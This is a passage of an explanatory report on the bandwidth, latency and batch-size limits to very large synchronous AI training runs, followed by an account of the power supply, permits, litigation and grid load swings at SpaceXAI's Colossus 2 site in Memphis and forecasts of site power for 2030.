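Memory sets a separate minimum for *m*. After each portion, the server has to read the gradient accumulated so far and write the new total. If its memory can read *R* numbers per second and write *R* per second at the same time, *m* must be at least *C*/(2*R*), or 591 tokens.

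### A run at the efficient limit

These two minimums determine how many servers one run can use efficiently.

1. Each weight matrix has *P*/(2*L*) entries, so *P*/(2*Ls*²) servers can share it.
2. With one block per pipeline stage, a replica has *L* such groups.
3. Keeping all stages busy takes at least 2*L* portions of *m* tokens. The batch is therefore large enough for *B*/(2*Lm*) replicas.
4. Multiplying these three numbers gives *PB*/(4*Ls*²*m*) servers.

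The compute needed comes from the Chinchilla rule, a result of a 2022 DeepMind study, by which a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each token takes six operations per parameter, so the run needs 120*P*² operations. The servers can perform that many in a training time of *t* seconds if

*P* = *BCt*/(480*Ls*²*m*)

The paper's standard values are a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and a training time of three months (7.9 million seconds). They give a model with about 12.6 trillion parameters, trained on 250 trillion tokens with 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

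This run would use about 2.5 million GPUs, the number Epoch AI projects for the largest run of late 2027. They would be divided into 34 replicas of 72,000 GPUs each. Within a replica, about 720 GPUs would share each matrix. That is far more than the 8 to 16 chips that Austin and colleagues consider worthwhile for most models, but the matrices would have about a hundred times as many entries as Falcon-180B's. A training step would last an eighth of a second, compared with 20 seconds in Meta's system.

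The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Doubling the batch or halving the number of blocks quadruples the possible compute. Doubling the network bandwidth halves *s* and raises the limit 16-fold, until something else becomes the bottleneck. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore trust the formula only to within a factor of 10 to 100.

They also built a fuller simulation that includes several levels of memory and network and searches for the fastest way to divide the work. They set the limit at the point where utilization falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For models that don't use mixture-of-experts, the limit is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with H100s, 3 × 10²⁸ with the older A100 and 3 × 10²⁷ with the still older V100. The H100's limit is lower than the A100's because its arithmetic speed increased by a larger factor than the speed of its data links.

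In the simulation, the batch size and the number of blocks grow with the model. Under its rules, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP has a batch of about 27 million tokens and a model of about 590 blocks. The ratio of batch size to number of blocks is close to the one in the simple example, which is why the two methods agree.

A company can go past this limit if it accepts lower utilization. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization typically falls with the third or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so ten times as many GPUs would do about five times as much work.

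### The latency wall

Latency imposes a stricter limit, which adding GPUs can't overcome. A training step can't begin until the previous step has updated the weights, and within a step each block needs the output of the one before it. Each of these operations takes some minimum time, however many GPUs share the work.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured that time on an A100. Even a tiny matrix multiplication took 4.5 microseconds because of the time needed to start and finish it. They add about the same for the network and assume a minimum delay of 9 microseconds per multiplication. This delay hardly matters at present, because a typical multiplication in training a large model takes 1 to 10 milliseconds.

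Each block requires two sequential multiplications in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. With *L* blocks and a delay of *d* seconds per multiplication, a training step takes at least 4*Ld* seconds.

1. With 100 blocks and 9 microseconds per multiplication, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can see 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
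4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 440 trillion parameters.
5. At six operations per parameter and token, the run uses 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

In general, the largest model that can finish in time has

*P* = *Bt*/(80*Ld*)

parameters, and its training again takes 120*P*² operations. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article about the paper, works through the same formula with 120 layers and gets 400 trillion parameters, with nearly the same compute.

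Latency reduces efficiency well before the wall. To keep every pipeline stage busy, a GPU must perform six multiplications for each of 2*L* portions of the batch, so an efficient step takes at least 12*Ld*, three times as long as the fastest possible step. The largest model that can be trained efficiently is therefore a third the size of the one at the wall and needs a ninth of the compute, about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

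The assumed 9 microseconds are optimistic for a large network. They require an all-reduce whose delay stays constant as participants are added, which the usual tree method doesn't provide. Congestion also adds delay. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's network hardware, explains that GPUs in a training system send their data in simultaneous bursts, so queues form at the switches and add about 20 microseconds to the slowest transfers. An all-reduce has to wait for its slowest transfer. If every multiplication took 29 microseconds instead of 9, the wall would drop about tenfold, to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

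Better hardware could also raise the latency wall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think engineers might cut latency tenfold at most without fundamentally new technology, which would allow 100 times as much compute. But latency has improved less than any other relevant hardware property since 2017, according to Epoch AI.

### Distances in Meta's network

In Meta's 100,000-GPU network, delay and bandwidth depend heavily on where the GPUs are. One layer of switches connects the GPUs in a rack, a second connects the racks in a zone, and a third connects the zones in a building. Direct links join each building's third-layer switches to those of every other building. Messages take longer when they cross more switches. Latency is highest between buildings, where Salpekar and colleagues report a 30-fold increase.

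The assumed delay of 9 microseconds is roughly half network and half GPU. If the network half, 4.5 microseconds, applied only within a rack and grew by Meta's ratios over longer distances, the network latency between racks would be 7 times higher. A multiplication shared between racks would then take 36 microseconds, and the latency wall would drop to about 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A multiplication shared between buildings would take 140 microseconds, lowering the wall to about 10²⁹ FLOP. The starting value is only a guess for Meta's network, but the example shows why the GPUs that share a layer have to be close together.

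Bandwidth also falls with distance. Meta's network has an oversubscription of 1:2.8 between zones and between buildings, so these links can carry only 36% of the data that the GPUs could send if all of them sent at once. If tensor-parallel traffic had to use these links, the smallest efficient piece would be 2.8 times as wide. Because the possible compute falls with the fourth power of that width, the efficient limit would drop about 60-fold, to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

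Slower links are less of a problem for exchanging gradients. In the example with 2.5 million GPUs, the exchange would take about 14 milliseconds per step at full bandwidth and 39 milliseconds at Meta's reduced rate. A 39-millisecond delay would still be considerable in a step of an eighth of a second if it couldn't overlap with computation, but it would hardly matter in a 20-second step like Meta's.

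Meta can keep a replica inside one building because its replicas have only 8,192 GPUs each. A replica of 72,000 GPUs would fill about three of Meta's buildings, which held roughly 25,000 GPUs each in the full-scale test. The pipeline would then have to run between buildings, which is possible because its traffic is modest.

High latency also makes small messages inefficient. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), a paper on Meta's communication software, explains that messages must be large enough to keep a link full during the time data takes to cross it. For example, a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second with a delay of 30 microseconds has 1.5 megabytes in transit when full, so a much smaller message leaves most of it empty. But messages that are too large cause congestion. Splitting the work into finer pieces makes the messages smaller while the distances between GPUs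 grow.

### Fast links beyond one server

Engineers can raise the bandwidth limit by joining more GPUs with fast links. In a standard H100 server, NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection, connects only eight GPUs. Nvidia's H100 SuperPOD design extends it across several servers and gives each server 4.5 times as much bandwidth to the others. This shrinks the smallest efficient piece from 26,400 rows to 5,900. Pieces this small fit into the memory on the chips, which removes another bottleneck.

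The simple formula would then put the bandwidth limit at 10³⁴ FLOP, so latency would become the limit, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This assumes that the fast links reach every server in the run. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s with NVLink speeds between all GPUs, utilization began to fall at 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 20 times the standard result but well below the formula's estimate.

Nvidia now sells racks in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs. The 720 GPUs that share a matrix in the example would occupy 10 such racks instead of 90 servers. If the chips and links were otherwise like those of the H100, the efficient limit would lie between 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the result for groups of eight, and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the result if NVLink could join any number of GPUs. Larger NVLink groups could therefore raise the limit by no more than a factor of 20.

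Newer chips could do better or worse than this range, depending on how their bandwidth compares with their arithmetic speed. The H100 already has less bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the A100. Lower latency would help most in combination with faster links. In the simulations, cutting all latencies to a tenth raises the limit to only 10²⁹ FLOP, but also giving all GPUs NVLink speeds raises it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

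### How large the batch can be

A larger batch eases both the bandwidth and latency limits because it gives the system more work to divide in each step and reduces the number of steps the run needs. How far a larger batch can push these limits therefore depends on the *critical batch size*.

While the batch is small, doubling it halves the number of steps and leaves the total amount of data the same. The saving shrinks as the gradient becomes less noisy. OpenAI researchers led by McCandlish described this in 2018 with the formula

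(*S*/*S*min − 1)(*D*/*D*min − 1) = 1

Here *S* is the number of steps and *D* the number of tokens that a model needs to reach a given loss. *S*min is the fewest steps that could suffice with an enormous batch, and *D*min is the fewest tokens that could suffice with a tiny one. The critical batch size is *D*min/*S*min. For any batch *B*, it follows that

*D* = *D*min(1 + *B*/*B*crit)

| Batch size | Data needed | Steps needed |
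|---|---:|---:|
| One tenth of critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| Ten times critical | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to ten times that cuts the number of steps by 45% but takes 5.5 times as much data, and therefore 5.5 times as much computation. Training at the critical size already takes twice the minimum amount of data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the critical batch size but still assume 20 tokens per parameter, without adding data to compensate for the larger batches. If their batches are that large, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would produce a somewhat weaker model than the same compute would with small batches.

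#### Growth with the dataset

The standard calculation assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. The reasoning is that a better model makes smaller errors, and detecting how to reduce them takes more data. Under the Chinchilla rule, the critical batch size therefore grows with the cube root of the dataset size, so 100 times as much data would allow a batch 4.6 times as large.

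Later experiments suggest that the critical batch size grows faster with the amount of training data. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on 20 to 1,280 tokens per parameter. For several batch sizes, they worked out how much data each model needed to reach the same loss, then fitted the formula above. The critical batch size grew as the dataset size to the power of 0.46, or about 0.5 when they included their larger runs. With 100 times as much data, the batch could be 8 to 10 times as large.

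Bergsma and colleagues also found that the critical batch size grew with the amount of training data, and that model size and loss had no effect of their own. Zhang and colleagues had reached almost the same result in 2024, with a power of 0.47, although they used a different training method and defined the critical size as the point where training needs 20% more data than the minimum.

More recently, *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) used an existing collection of about 3,000 training runs to fit a new formula that predicts loss from model size, batch size and number of steps. The critical batch size again depended strongly on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size. In this formula, the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data grows even faster, as dataset size to the power of 0.57.

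These differences become large for a dataset of 250 trillion tokens, the size used in the example at the efficient limit. The simulation allows a batch of about 27 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' law gives about 105 million with the constant Epoch AI quotes, and about 135 million with the one Bergsma and colleagues quote. Schaipp finds a best batch of about 95 million. A 2024 law from DeepSeek, which bases batch size on total compute, implies about 700 million.

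All of these figures are extreme extrapolations. One of the larger runs in *Power Lines* trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens, 1/2,500 of the data in the example. Agreement between several small-scale studies makes growth with roughly the square root of dataset size more plausible than growth with the cube root, but doesn't establish that the trend continues to the scale of the example.

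However, *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size rose quickly early in the training of OLMo, an open model, and then leveled off, with both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. If it stays level, training for longer may not allow a much larger batch. But these measurements were taken at different points within single runs, while Bergsma and colleagues compared finished runs of different lengths, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

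In the same study, a run that began with a small batch and enlarged it as the critical batch size rose needed 43% fewer steps to train the smaller OLMo model to a slightly lower loss. If that saving carried over to the largest models, the latency wall would rise about threefold.

The optimizer, the method that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how large a batch can usefully be. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) used one that keeps the overall size of the weights constant. In training on 10.4 billion tokens, batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens gave almost the same loss. The critical size for this dataset would be only about 1 million tokens under Zhang and colleagues' law. Schaipp notes that Muon, another newer optimizer, also allows larger batches than the standard optimizer.

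Developers still have reason to be careful about batch size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used Zhang and colleagues' law to choose its batch sizes and kept them at least 20% below the predicted critical size. According to Schaipp, the batch sizes that waste no more than 5% of a run's compute span only about a fourfold range.

### How far the assumptions move the limit

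The next table shows the point at which utilization begins to fall in the paper's simulations when one assumption changes. The last two batch-size results show how much that point depends on a quantity nobody has measured at this scale.

| Assumption | Utilization begins to fall |
|---|---:|
| Standard case: H100s, three months, no experts | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
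| All latencies cut to a tenth | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink speeds between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Batch grows by Zhang and colleagues' law | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Batch grows by DeepSeek's law | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

The result for Zhang and colleagues' law deserves the most weight, because *Power Lines* and Schaipp support similar growth. That law would raise the efficient limit by a factor of 150, to close to the original latency wall, but the wall would rise too. With DeepSeek's law, the latency wall could reach 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

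Another weak point is the calculation's assumption about the model's shape. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph took their rule for the number of blocks from the models in the Chinchilla study, whose designers hadn't tested whether that depth was best. Halving the number of blocks quadruples the possible compute, so a company could do larger training runs with wider, shallower models if these learn as well as deeper ones. Nobody has published good evidence on how much worse they would learn.

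According to the formulas, doubling a run from three months to six would also quadruple the compute it could use, because the extra time allows a larger model, which can occupy more GPUs. Epoch AI observes that runs rarely last longer than six months, since the hardware and methods become outdated.

Companies often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. This lowers the limits. With 200 tokens per parameter and the same batch, the latency wall would drop to a tenth, although the larger dataset would probably permit a larger batch and offset part of this drop.

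The simulation also assumes that no GPU fails and that every expert receives the same number of tokens. It ignores the attention calculation, in which a model relates the tokens of a text to one another. Real systems would therefore have lower utilization than the simulation predicts for the same hardware and batch size.

### How close training runs are to these limits

In late 2024 the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which expected the largest runs to reach the efficient limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in around three years. But at Epoch's own growth rate of four to five times a year, this 400-fold increase would take 3.7 to 4.3 years, so the largest run would reach the limit between mid-2028 and early 2029.

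The largest existing site, Colossus 2, is too small to reach the standard limit in three months. If all 1.475 million of its H100-equivalents worked on one run at 40% utilization with 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in that time, a quarter of the limit. For now, the number of chips at one site restricts a run more than data movement does.

If batches can grow as the newer studies suggest, cost will probably limit the size of training runs before data movement does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. A run of that size is only a third of the efficient limit under Zhang and colleagues' law.

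The calculation applies to one synchronous run. A company with five million H100s could split them between two runs of 2.5 million each, and both would stay within the standard limit. If it used all five million to train a single model, communication would slow them somewhat, but based on the estimated decline in utilization, training would still be about 60% to 70% faster than with half as many.

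## Colossus 2 in Memphis and the supply of power to one site

The data-movement calculation allows a run on at most about 2.5 million GPUs at full efficiency. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, 2.5 million H100-equivalents need about 2.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. No single site has that much. Colossus 2, the largest, reached about 1.25 GW in November 2026, almost entirely from gas turbines that its owner had brought in.

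### Capacity and actual consumption

Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power and estimates that facility power is 20% to 50% higher. The table shows its IT power figures for November 30, 2026, and the resulting range of facility power.

| Site | State | IT power (MW) | Facility power (MW) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,500–1,870 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1,037 | 1,240–1,560 |
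| Abilene | Texas | 824 | 990–1,240 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | 676 | 810–1,010 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | 636 | 760–950 |

A site's average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of its facility power, because chips are sometimes idle and equipment needs maintenance. If Colossus 2 has a facility power of 1,620 MW, 1.3 times its IT power, it uses between 970 and 1,300 MW on average. The supply still has to cover the peak, so facility power determines how many power lines and generators a site needs.

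The ranking is uncertain. Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by only a factor of 1.2. The order also changed within weeks. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and ranked New Carlisle first. Capacity arrives in large steps, often a whole building at a time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) shows Abilene rising from 421 to 824 MW between October 28 and November 1, though part of that increase was a correction.

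As of November 6, these were the largest sites by planned IT power:

| Site | Planned IT power (MW) | Completion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2027 |

Only Fairwater Wisconsin would have enough power for the 2.5-million-GPU run, unless newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity.

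### How Colossus 2 got its power

Utilities told SpaceXAI (called xAI until SpaceX acquired it in 2026) that its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, would have to wait years for a grid connection. The company brought in mobile gas generators instead and had the first chips running about four months later, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview. The site has since been connected to the grid, which now supplies it with 300 MW.

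The company repeated this at Colossus 2 on a larger scale. On March 7, 2025, it bought a warehouse of about a million square feet in Memphis and 100 acres next to it. By August 22 the site had 119 chillers, enough to cool roughly 200 MW of equipment. According to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed 15 months to build as much.

The turbines are just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where SpaceXAI bought a disused Duke Energy power plant and ran power lines to the data center. Mississippi's regulators let the company operate trailer-mounted turbines for up to a year without an air permit. Many of the turbines came from the rental company Solaris, and SpaceXAI accounted for 67% of Solaris's order book.

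Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reconstructs the site's growth, partly from SpaceX's stock-market filing. The table adds the two November figures.

| Date | IT power (MW) | Equipment |
|---|---:|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 239 | First cluster, about 110,000 GB200 processors |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 | Second cluster, 110,000 GB300 processors |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 | At least 220,000 more GB300 processors |
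| November 6, 2026 | 946 | No change |
| November 30, 2026 | 1,246 | Further expansion |
| February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 | Third building complete |

Colossus 2 reached 946 MW less than 16 months after land clearing began. Generating capacity in Southaven had to grow just as fast, rising from 495 MW in late 2025 to about 1,300 MW in mid-May 2026, when Cleanview counted 59 turbines and found that Colossus 2 still had no utility power. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that by July the plant had 69 temporary turbines with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW.

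The site had 946 MW of IT power and needed between 1,140 and 1,420 MW at its peak, so it had spare turbines. An isolated plant needs this reserve because it can't draw on the grid when a turbine breaks down.

SpaceXAI also installed batteries. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub* counts 720 Tesla Megapacks in a satellite image from July 2026. If each stores about 4 megawatt-hours, as recent models do, they could supply 1.4 GW for about two hours. The batteries can cover a short failure or a sudden change in load, but they can't replace generators.

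#### Permits and lawsuits

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, arguing that the company was running a power plant without the required permits. According to the complaint, the plant had 27 turbines, which could emit an estimated 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Regulators' emails later showed 59 unpermitted turbines, about twice as many as xAI had admitted, according to Stanciuc (2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*).

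When the NAACP asked for an emergency injunction in May, SpaceXAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security.

The case depends on whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile equipment, which is exempt from the permit rules. On October 30 a federal judge ruled that it does not and let the suit proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had not yet decided on the injunction. Mississippi's environmental agency responded that the ruling didn't bind it, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. The agency also found that SpaceXAI had begun construction in Southaven without stormwater permits,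 and the company expects to be fined up to $6.1 million for doing so.

SpaceXAI agreed in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines within about a year. A permanent plant with 41 turbines is to replace them. Mississippi approved the plant in March, and the state's permit board upheld that decision after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

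None of these disputes had shut down the turbines by the end of November. A fine of $6.1 million is negligible for a site that cost more than $35 billion. An injunction would be far more serious because it could cut off most of the site's power at once.

#### The grid connection

At the end of November 2026, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Elon Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt. TVA did not confirm that figure (Skidmore, 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*), and it's unclear how much of the power was available immediately.

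SpaceXAI needs the connection even to keep the site at its present size, although it is widely described as a way to expand. The 41 permanent turbines will have a capacity of about 1.24 GW, and the site's peak demand is already between 1.5 and 1.87 GW, so the permanent turbines can't run Colossus 2 alone once the temporary ones are gone.

If Musk's figure is right, the plant and the grid together will supply about 2.2 GW. At the 1,531 MW of IT power projected for early 2027, peak demand would be 1.8 to 2.3 GW, leaving little or no reserve. SpaceXAI has ordered five larger turbines totaling 1.9 GW, which would add reserve capacity, but they need permits and fuel too.

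### What stands in the way of a larger site

Some obstacles physically limit the power a site can receive through its existing connections, but most only delay construction or make it more expensive.

#### Lines and pipelines

A transmission line has a maximum load. For a long alternating-current line, a common guide to how much it can carry is

*P* = *V*²/*Z*

where *V* is the voltage and *Z*, the surge impedance, depends on how the line is built. With 765 kilovolts, the highest voltage in use on the American grid, and a surge impedance of about 260 ohms, one circuit carries about 2.25 GW. Shorter lines can carry more, and a corridor with two such circuits can deliver about 6 to 7 GW. That is enough for 4 to 5.8 GW of IT power, around twice what Microsoft plans in Wisconsin. A still larger site would need a second corridor or its own power plant.

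On-site generation depends on gas pipelines in the same way. If the permanent plant in Southaven is 37% efficient, it needs about 7.5 million cubic meters of gas a day at full power. Cleanview reports that in May 2026 the site had only a small domestic gas line and no connection to a large pipeline. This is hard to reconcile with 1.3 GW of turbines all running at once. Either the line carried more gas than a small domestic line normally would, or the turbines were running well below capacity.

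Engineers can overcome both limits by building more lines or pipelines, but these cross other people's land and need their own permits.

#### Waiting times

Before a large customer can connect, the grid operator must study whether its lines and power plants can handle the load, and then build whatever is missing. Connecting in Virginia or in PJM, the grid region that includes it, can take more than five years, according to Cleanview. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) puts the queue of large loads at 108 GW. Some of that will never be built, because developers often apply in several places for one project.

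Colossus 2 had a shorter wait for a grid connection. In May 2025 the Memphis utility was studying options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW, and the connection came 18 months later. The old power plant in Southaven still had its high-voltage lines, which may have helped. But SpaceXAI would have missed more than a year of computing if it had waited for the grid before installing chips.

On-site turbines avoid the wait for a grid connection, but some large gas turbines have waits of more than five years themselves, according to an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA. SpaceXAI avoided this wait by renting small turbines and spending about $2 billion on mobile ones. Few others can do the same while one customer accounts for two thirds of a rental company's orders. Large transformers, which a site needs to reduce the grid's high voltage to a usable level, are mostly built to order and can also take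 years to arrive.

Local opposition adds to the delay and can stop a project. In Southaven, neighbors complain of a constant drone that a $7 million sound wall does little to reduce. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that American voters rejected data center projects in many communities on November 3, 2026. A rejection blocks only the one location, so the project may still be built elsewhere.

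#### Costs

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity has to grow with computing power. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have permanent cooling for about 1,390 MW in early 2027, which is less than its projected IT power, and suggests that mobile coolers could make up the difference. Cooling takes land, equipment and extra power, which add to the cost of a site but don't cap its size at the scale of present sites.

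The new power plants and lines for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana cost roughly $20 billion. The utility, Entergy, had said that Meta would pay for them, but conceded in October 2026 that ordinary customers might have to pay some of the cost.

Delay usually costs the developer more than any of this. Cleanview estimates that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, delaying one gigawatt by a year forgoes $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue, five or six times what SpaceX agreed to pay for its mobile turbines. The estimate is for revenue, not profit, and assumes that customers are ready to buy all the capacity. Even so, it explains why a company would accept expensive power and years of litigation to start sooner.

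#### Building near the power supply

SpaceXAI chose an empty warehouse and then looked for electricity, but a company can also choose a location where power is easier to get. The Chinese company Envision, which makes wind turbines and batteries, has put its chips in the Galaxy campus it built at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, one of China's main regions for wind power.

The campus started operating on November 1, 2026, with 118 MW of IT power, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has. Epoch AI puts its computing capacity at 48,000 H100-equivalents, or about 400 per megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 per megawatt at Colossus 2. To match Colossus 2 with the same equipment, the campus would need about 3.6 GW. Plentiful power may therefore matter more to companies that can't buy the most efficient chips.

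### Why training makes the load swing

A site needs enough power, and its supply and demand must stay balanced. Synchronous training disturbs this balance. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains the problem with measurements from real training jobs.

A GPU runs close to its maximum power while it multiplies matrices, but its consumption can fall almost to the idle level when it waits for the all-reduce or for a checkpoint. In a synchronous system, all GPUs do this at nearly the same moment. If each of 100,000 GPUs drops by 500 watts, the site's load falls by 50 MW and then jumps back when the next step begins. The cycle can repeat more than once a second or only every few tens of seconds, depending on the job.

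The swing grows in proportion to the number of GPUs working in step as one system, not to the size of the site. If the site ran many unrelated jobs instead, their swings would partly cancel. For *n* jobs of equal size with independent timing, the typical total swing grows with √*n* instead of *n*, so 100 small jobs would cause about a tenth of the swing of one job using all the same GPUs. Inference doesn't create similar power patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

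#### What the swings do to a grid

Power plants can't follow such fast changes. Nvidia says generators take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand. A sudden drop leaves them producing power that nobody is using. Other customers may see their lights flicker as the voltage changes.

Repetition makes this worse. Parts of a power system have natural frequencies at which they oscillate, and small pushes at one of those frequencies can build up into large movements. Choukse and colleagues list three ranges, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second:

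| Frequency | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Regions of the grid joined by long transmission lines |
| About 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighboring plants |
| About 7 to over 100 Hz | The shafts of turbines and generators, which twist back and forth |

In the training job measured for the paper, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which overlaps with the first two ranges but not the third. The measurements therefore support the danger of oscillations across the grid better than the paper's most dramatic warning, that training could break turbine shafts. Faster training steps could change that. The theoretical run on 2.5 million GPUs would finish a step every eighth of a second, or 8 Hz.

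In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off grid oscillations that grew quickly and ended only when operators disconnected the plant. The source was about 200 MW, and the oscillations caused no serious disruption. A large training job, however, could produce a bigger power swing and sustain it for months.

Utilities can respond by limiting how many megawatts the load can rise or fall per second, how far it can vary over short periods, and how much of the variation can lie in a dangerous frequency range, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. A system that can't meet the local limits can't run at full size there.

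Swings in power demand are harder to absorb with a private plant than with a large grid, because each swing is a larger share of the plant's output. Until TVA connected Colossus 2 to the grid, the site had only its own turbines and batteries to absorb them.

#### Remedies

The fastest remedy to install is software that runs useless calculations on GPUs whenever their power draw drops. Microsoft's version, Firefly, could keep a GPU at up to full power and slowed training by less than 5%. It has to check each GPU every millisecond, which uses considerable CPU time, and a fault in the filler program can crash the training job. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that similar software eliminated the pulses from a training cluster that spanned a whole region.

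Nvidia built a similar function into its GB200 chips. The operator sets a minimum power level and limits how fast consumption can rise or fall. In a simulation based on the measured job, setting the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. At a site that uses 1 GW, this would waste about 105 MW, almost as much power as the Galaxy campus has.

The hardware function can't satisfy every utility. Its minimum can't go above 90% of rated power, and short peaks reach 110%, so power can still vary by 20% of the rating. A utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW would reject it. The function also wears out. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for a GPU, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives one to two years, depending on use, and Oracle chose software instead.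 Oracle's doubts carry some weight because it operates such racks for customers.

Batteries or capacitors in each rack waste much less. They charge while the GPUs communicate and discharge while they compute, which can even lower the peak demand of the site. Smoothing a single step takes little storage, but a sudden stop takes a lot:

1. If the load drops by 500 MW for one second, the storage has to absorb about 140 kilowatt-hours.
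2. If a 1 GW job stops and the power plants need ten minutes to reduce their output evenly to zero, the storage has to absorb about 83,000 kilowatt-hours, 600 times as much.

Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend rack storage for the regular swings and GPU controls for starts and stops, with large batteries for the biggest sites. The 720 Megapacks in Memphis could store about 2.9 million kilowatt-hours, far more than such a stop requires.

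These remedies use extra energy, require more equipment or slow the system slightly. The published measurements suggest an energy loss of about a tenth at worst, so load swings make a large synchronous system more expensive but do not rule it out. However, most of the tests were on systems well below one gigawatt.

### Forecasts for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. Colossus 2 reached the lower part of that range four years before 2030. Fairwater Wisconsin would need about 2.7 GW of facility power in 2028 if its overhead is 20%, Epoch AI's usual assumption for the largest cloud companies. That would put it near the middle of the range.

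Epoch AI later forecast the power needs of the largest training runs instead of the largest campus, and expected these runs to need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. No site under construction would reach 4 GW. But Epoch AI lists sites only after construction has begun, and Colossus 2 passed 1 GW less than two years after the company bought the warehouse, so a site that reaches 4 GW by 2030 might not be listed yet. If the facility power of the largest site keeps growing at the rate implied by Colossus 2 today and Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028, it would pass 4 GW during 2029. This estimate uses only those two data points, and the Fairwater figure is a plan.

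The upper end, 16 GW, looks out of reach for one site. It is about six times the planned demand of Fairwater Wisconsin, more than twice what a two-circuit 765-kilovolt corridor can deliver, and almost 80% of the 20.4 GW that Epoch AI counts across the 99 AI data centers it tracks. A company that wanted to use that much power for one run would have to spread the run across several sites. Epoch AI has worked out how 23 sites could share a 10 GW run.

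## Epoch AI's design for a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

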